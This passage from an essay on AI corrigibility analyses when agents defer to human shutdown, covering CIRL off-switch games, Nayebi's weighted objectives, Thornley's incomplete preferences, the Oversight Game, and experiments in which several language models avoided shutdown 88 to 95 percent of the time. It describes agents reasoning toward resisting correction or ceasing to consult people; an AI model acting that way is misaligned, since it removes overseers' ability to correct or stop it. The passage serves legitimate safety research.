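MIRI's supporters can agree with nearly all of this. They want an off switch as a fallback in case the method for learning values is wrong. The defence assumes that the method will reach the right answer given enough evidence, but designers with such a method wouldn't need the fallback. Yudkowsky says that a perfect method would produce a "sovereign", an AI that people could trust to act alone, but it still wouldn't produce one that let them shut it down to fix a missing line of code.

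This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. An agent with a sound learning method does little harm by resisting, but if the method is unsound, the agent's original uncertainty won't stop it from resisting.

A CIRL agent's interest in learning is also limited to θ. In the agent's view, an engineer who wants to replace its prior isn't giving it evidence about θ. The agent may expect the new prior to lead its successor to the wrong goal, and therefore resist the change as a machine with a fixed goal would resist a new one. A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* comments that CIRL provides only one level of corrigibility, since users can correct what the agent believes about its objective but not how it forms those beliefs.

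Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much harm a small error would do. Russell imagines a prior that excludes people's true utility function but includes one close enough to give them at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. He thinks that outcome would probably still be much better than anything they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule anyone can now state will arrive at a utility function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

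Neither of them proves his claim. Russell measures closeness by how much utility people receive, so his example assumes that the remaining error is harmless. Skalse and Abate found that a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a badly wrong reward function, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption. A more modest hope is that research on human psychology will keep up with AI, so that designers always have a good enough model for the agents they are building.

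### Learning about people without asking them

An agent that still has a lot to learn about people may not need to learn it from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human in the off-switch game is "the *only* source of information about the objective". *The Veto Variable* therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

Other sources of information can make a person's answers less valuable. Suppose the coffee-or-tea robot, initially 70 percent sure that its user wants coffee, can ask her or read a record of her past orders. Her answer and the record are each 90 percent reliable, and their errors are independent. Asking is worth 0.2 if the robot hasn't read the record.

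If the robot reads the record first, it will be right on 90 mornings out of 100. Her answer can then improve its choice only if the record indicates tea and she says "coffee". Out of 100 mornings, this happens on 6.3 when she wants coffee and 2.7 when she wants tea. Switching to coffee therefore makes the robot right on 3.6 more mornings, so asking is now worth only 0.036. If the time lost by asking is worth 0.05, the robot will read the record and never ask, even though asking would have been worthwhile without the record.

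Prediction can have the same effect. If the robot can already predict what she will say, hearing it gives the robot no new information. An advanced agent might learn so much about a person, and model her so accurately, that it rarely needed to speak to her.

People may still know facts about the world that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows someone's utility function exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked some important fact. For example, a robot might know exactly how much Alice values a quiet room, but not that builders have started work next to the hotel. If Alice knew about the work, the robot would have a reason to listen to her even though it already knew her preferences.

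People may also want machines to consult them. If Alice cares about making her own decisions, θ should include that preference, and a fully updated agent would keep asking her because she wants to be asked, rather than to learn her preferences.

### Doubt that nothing can settle

Designers might try to stop the agent from becoming fully updated by giving it doubts that no evidence could remove. The agent would stay uncertain but lose its interest in learning. When an agent can't learn more about θ, it picks the action that does best on average over the values it considers possible, as the paperclip robot does once the demonstrations are over. In the three-goal example, such an agent would have no reason to study people and could do no better by itself than the compromise worth 0.5.

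We can't conclude from people's score of 0.7 that this agent would hand over to them. People get that score only because what they do depends on which goal is right, so the agent could learn the goal by watching them, and evidence could settle its doubts after all.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing, h, whichever goal is right. Shutting down is then worth EU(h). If h is also among the agent's options, then

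EU(h) ≤ maxₐ EU(a)

so the agent can do at least as well by itself. The agent has a reason to hand over only if people's behaviour reflects something it doesn't know, and in that case it also has a reason to watch.

Cases between these two are possible. People may know things about themselves that their behaviour reveals only slowly, and an agent that had to act before it learned these things might let people take over. A more capable agent would probably find a faster way to learn what they know.

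*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different problem. A CIRL agent is uncertain which utility function a person has, but it assumes she has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them against each other. If he was right, there may be no true θ to find. The agent would still treat her behaviour as evidence about θ. It might eventually settle on the function that fits her best, or remain uncertain between several and act on their average. Either way, it would stop wanting to learn without having found out what she values.

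### Preferences that change by themselves

Dropping CIRL's assumption that θ stays the same is a better way to keep learning worthwhile. People's tastes change, so what an agent learned about them last year may be out of date.

Suppose a user always wants either coffee or tea, and each night there is a 1 percent chance that she switches to the other. The robot asks her today and gets a perfectly reliable answer. If d is the chance of a switch each night, the probability that she wants the same drink n days later is

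½ × (1 + (1 − 2d)ⁿ)

This falls to about 91 percent after 10 days, 77 percent after 30 and 57 percent after 100. If the robot never asks again, it will eventually know almost nothing about what she wants. If asking has no drawback, the robot gains by asking her every morning for as long as it works for her.

If each question lowers the reward by 0.1, the robot should ask every fifth morning. It then loses about 0.04 per morning on average from questions and wrong drinks together. If her tastes change only a tenth as often, it should ask every fourteenth morning. The best interval grows roughly with the square root of the average time between changes in her tastes, so the robot still has a reason to ask when they change slowly, but not very often.

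This works only if the robot can't predict the changes. A user who switches from coffee to tea every June gives it nothing new to learn once it knows the pattern. The changes must also happen without the robot's influence, because a robot that can influence her tastes might gain more by changing them than by learning them. And the robot may find it easier to track her tastes by looking at what she buys than by asking her.

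Changing preferences do less to make the agent defer to people again. Suppose people's goal keeps changing, so the three-goal agent has to keep studying them and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.9. People notice their own changes of mind, so they still score 0.7 without the agent. The agent would always have a reason to learn about them, but by its own calculation it would still do better if it kept them from switching it off.

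## Can the guarantee be strengthened, or replaced by one that does not depend on learning?

Neth argues that any proof that AI agents will defer to people faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, lead to an interesting conclusion that may apply to few real agents, while weak assumptions apply to many agents but establish little. He allows that some assumptions in between might avoid both problems, but he can't say whether anyone will find them because we know so little about future agents.

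Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever resist correction. For example, an agent could run some other program and resist correction only if that program finishes. Predicting the agent's behaviour would then require predicting whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no program can do in every case. Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible for a limited number of steps. So a useful guarantee has to restrict the agents or the time it covers, or allow some chance of failure.

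### Guarantees that nearly hold

One possible middle ground is to work out how much goes wrong when a condition nearly holds. Suppose an agent has a probability δ of mishandling the evidence it receives, and its best and worst outcomes differ by L. Each error loses at most L, so the possibility of errors lowers the value of asking by at most δL. If an agent that never made errors would gain G from asking, this agent should still ask as long as

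δ < G / L

For the robot that is 70 percent sure its user wants coffee, G is 0.2 and L is 1. So if it expects to mishandle fewer than 20 percent of her answers, it should ask her, however bad its errors are. This is compatible with Neth's proof that any self-doubt can justify refusing information, because the proof uses a choice in which G is tiny.

Similarly, a robot should defer as long as people's error rate is below G / M, where M is the most that one wrong answer could lose. In the hotel example where the booking is worth between −40 and 60, the limit is 8/60, or about 13 percent. In the version where Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel, it is 0.5/90, or about 0.6 percent. Both limits are lower than the 31 and 1.2 percent calculated earlier because they hold whichever answers are wrong, while Neth spreads the errors evenly.

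The difference is largest for rare disasters. If errors are evenly spread, the robot with the plan that might turn the sky orange will ask people as long as fewer than 18 percent of their answers are misleading. If errors aren't evenly spread, the limit is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. People could be right 99 percent of the time and still approve the plan in the one case in a hundred where it would be terrible. The robot would then learn nothing from their approval, so it would have no reason to ask.

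Designers could also settle for a high probability of deference. But an agent that fails to defer once in 10,000 decisions on average has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent decisions. Neth replies that one failure may be irreversible, such as causing human extinction, using up a non-renewable resource or permanently changing people's preferences. A small failure rate is fine for hotel bookings, but an agent that can do something irreversible would need a far smaller one.

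### An agent that doesn't care how long it runs

Some researchers have tried to make agents accept control for reasons that don't depend on learning. The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts with the agent's preferences about shutdown. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved that under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. If it expects to do better by shutting down, it will try to get the button pressed.

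Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It can prefer one course of events to another if both last equally long, but it has no preference between a shorter one and a longer one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer one if it came with a single extra coin, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference if it came with a thousand.

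Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have tried to train agents like this. Their 2026 paper covers both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Thorstad describes the tests in gridworlds, which are small maps divided into squares. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The researchers use two measures:

- *Neutrality* is −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that the run lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time.
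- *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could expect to collect in a run of the same length.

The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures, but they can perform badly by ordinary standards. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before its scheduled shutdown, or 100 if it delays. An ordinary agent delays and gets 100. A perfectly neutral agent delays half the time and averages 50.5. Its Usefulness score is still perfect because the measure compares it only with runs of the same length.

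Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you're better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. Someone who argues this way ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

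Neutrality also doesn't make an agent obedient. The agent in this example delays its own shutdown half the time. Its preferences give it no reason to make sacrifices to run longer, but also no reason to stop when asked.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi gives the agent a direct reason to wait for approval. His agent adds up five scores, with weights that put deference first and the task last. These example weights satisfy his conditions for a single decision:

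| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if access is unchanged, down to −1 if it changes | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it tells the human is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if it keeps other options open, otherwise −1 | 3 |
| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

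Waiting instead of acting raises the deference part of the total from −7 to 7, a gain of 14. At worst, it could lower the truthfulness part by 8, the impact part by 3 and the task part by 2, a total loss of 13. So the agent always does better by waiting, even if it is certain of what the human wants and knows that she often makes mistakes. Rob would propose the hotel to Alice no matter how misleading her answers were.

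The drawback is that the agent asks about everything. A self-driving car built this way would wait for approval even from a toddler. The agent's usefulness also depends on the human. Nayebi gives the example of someone who approves every proposal, including an action worth −2 when switching off would be worth −1, so the agent does harm despite being perfectly corrigible. To prove that people benefit, he has to assume that the human rejects an action whenever switching off looks better given what she knows, and that switching off does no harm on average.

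Nayebi also considers an agent that has learned its scores imperfectly. Suppose its total score is never wrong by more than m, and its plan falls short of the best one by at most c. The chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has too much impact is then at most C(c + 4m), where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the example weights, C is 7/3, so if m and c are both 0.01, the limit is about 12 percent.

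This is the kind of approximate guarantee that Neth's dilemma calls for, but it still needs the strong assumption that the error stays below m in every situation the agent could meet, not just on average. A neural network can be accurate on nearly all its test cases and still be badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

The multi-round version of the theorem is much weaker. Its limit on the chance of failure includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.05, this factor is 168,421 after five rounds. Nayebi's conditions on the weights can all hold at once only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so a reward one round later must count for less than a tenth as much. He acknowledges that larger weights alone won't work for discount factors of 1/2 or more, and suggests restricting the range of rewards. In its current form, the theorem gives little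 assurance about agents that plan far ahead.

Developers would have to train all five scores into a real system. Nayebi suggests a training signal for each, such as tests of factual accuracy for the truthfulness score and a reward learned from human ratings for the task score. He proves results about such an agent but offers no experiments with one.

### Learning when to ask

An agent that needs approval for every step isn't much help to a busy person. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent could learn to ask only when there is danger. They start with a trained system that nobody can modify, which proposes an action at every step. A separate agent chooses either to "play", which carries out the proposal, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks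 and she oversees. She can't override an agent that plays, because Overman and Bayati want to study agents that accept oversight voluntarily.

Neither player infers the other's rewards. In the main version, both receive the same penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. In one experiment, the penalties are 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the system is about to do something unsafe, the payoffs for that step are:

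| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Overman and Bayati prove that if at least one pair of policies is completely safe, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight. With that pair, neither player can reduce oversight alone without giving up safety. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the human doesn't lose when the agent gains by playing instead of asking. This follows immediately if both players have the same reward. It also holds in some games with different rewards, provided that a single function tracks what each player gains by changing policy and the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

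If these conditions only nearly hold, the human's loss is still limited. Suppose each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step. If the agent gains by playing, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so a difference of one cent per step could cost her up to four dollars.

The standard learning method for these games leads to an equilibrium, but not necessarily a safe one. In the table, it is also an equilibrium for the agent to play and the human to trust, because neither asking nor overseeing helps without the other. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions doesn't change this. This bad equilibrium is fragile, since the agent should ask if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the human is overseeing. But a person who completely trusts the system might never oversee it.

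In the experiments, the players found the good equilibrium. For the first experiment, the researchers trained the original system in a gridworld, then added lava across its usual route. The simulated human knew which moves were dangerous but not where the goal was, and corrected the system by picking a safe move at random. Once trained, the pair reached the goal without touching the lava and intervened on about 28 percent of steps.

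The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or smart locks. One language model played the agent and another played the human, each with about 30 billion parameters. On 30 scenarios held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw at 99.8 percent of risky steps and 2.7 percent of safe ones. This shows that developers can train language models to ask selectively, but not that real people would learn to oversee at the right moments.

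The players also learned from penalties that the researchers had written. Somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, which is the kind of work CIRL was meant to spare designers. Listing dangers is easier than fully describing what people want, but a dangerous action missing from the list carries no penalty.

### Is uncertainty still needed?

Overman and Bayati stress that their method doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* appears to contradict them. Its central result, which Benavoli and colleagues had already proved for their signalling game, is that a robot will stay under the supervision of a fallible human only if it models its uncertainty about what she wants. The paper extends this result to a human who can't tell similar options apart.

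This result applies to a robot that can choose any available action and cares only about the outcome for the human. Nayebi's agent has another reason to defer, because waiting earns a reward. The agent in the Oversight Game cannot fix a bad proposal itself. If it could replace the unsafe action with a safe one, it would stop asking, because that would avoid the 0.2 in penalties for asking and oversight. So an agent doesn't need uncertainty if designers reward deference directly or leave it no other way to avoid a mistake, but the central result still holds if they do neither.

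*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* gives shutdown orders strict priority over the task instead of relying on uncertainty, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying one. A finite penalty for disobedience would not be enough, because a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. Mathematicians call such strictly ranked values non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains adds up to the larger one. Nayebi gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers by limiting how much the task can be worth.

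An agent that gives obedience strict priority over everything else would abandon its whole task to lower its chance of missing an order from one in a million to one in two million. The agent also has to learn that staying on is good when the human wants it on and bad when she orders it off. According to the paper, this idea is simple but hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

The incomplete preferences in the paper's title belong to the human, unlike those in Thornley's proposal. Suppose Alice can't rank a quiet hotel against a central one. If she has to choose, she may pick the quiet one on Monday and the central one on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the switch as an error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The paper recommends letting people answer that they can't compare the options, whereas developers who train language models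 on human preferences usually make people pick one.

### Is the price worth paying?

Thorstad questions whether designers need to give up so much performance, a loss that researchers call a safety tax. He thinks arguments about existential risk depend on whether agents would shut down on request when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, which is a narrower problem than the one Thornley poses. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its button and cares only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's preferences would mind tampering with the button after they had asked it to stop.

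He is also unconvinced by the experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply stopped the resistance completely.

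Thorstad points out that this was one task, in which continuing would have done no serious harm. The models also date from 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. But *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* also reports Schlatter's finding that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. Developers use the system prompt for instructions that should take precedence over the user's, yet putting the instruction there didn't reliably give it that precedence.

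Thorstad's defence depends on agents caring about what people want, or at least treating a request to stop as evidence of danger. An agent whose training had gone wrong might do neither, and designers want extra protection for that case. How much performance they should sacrifice for it depends on how often training goes wrong in this way. They can't learn that from a test with maths problems.
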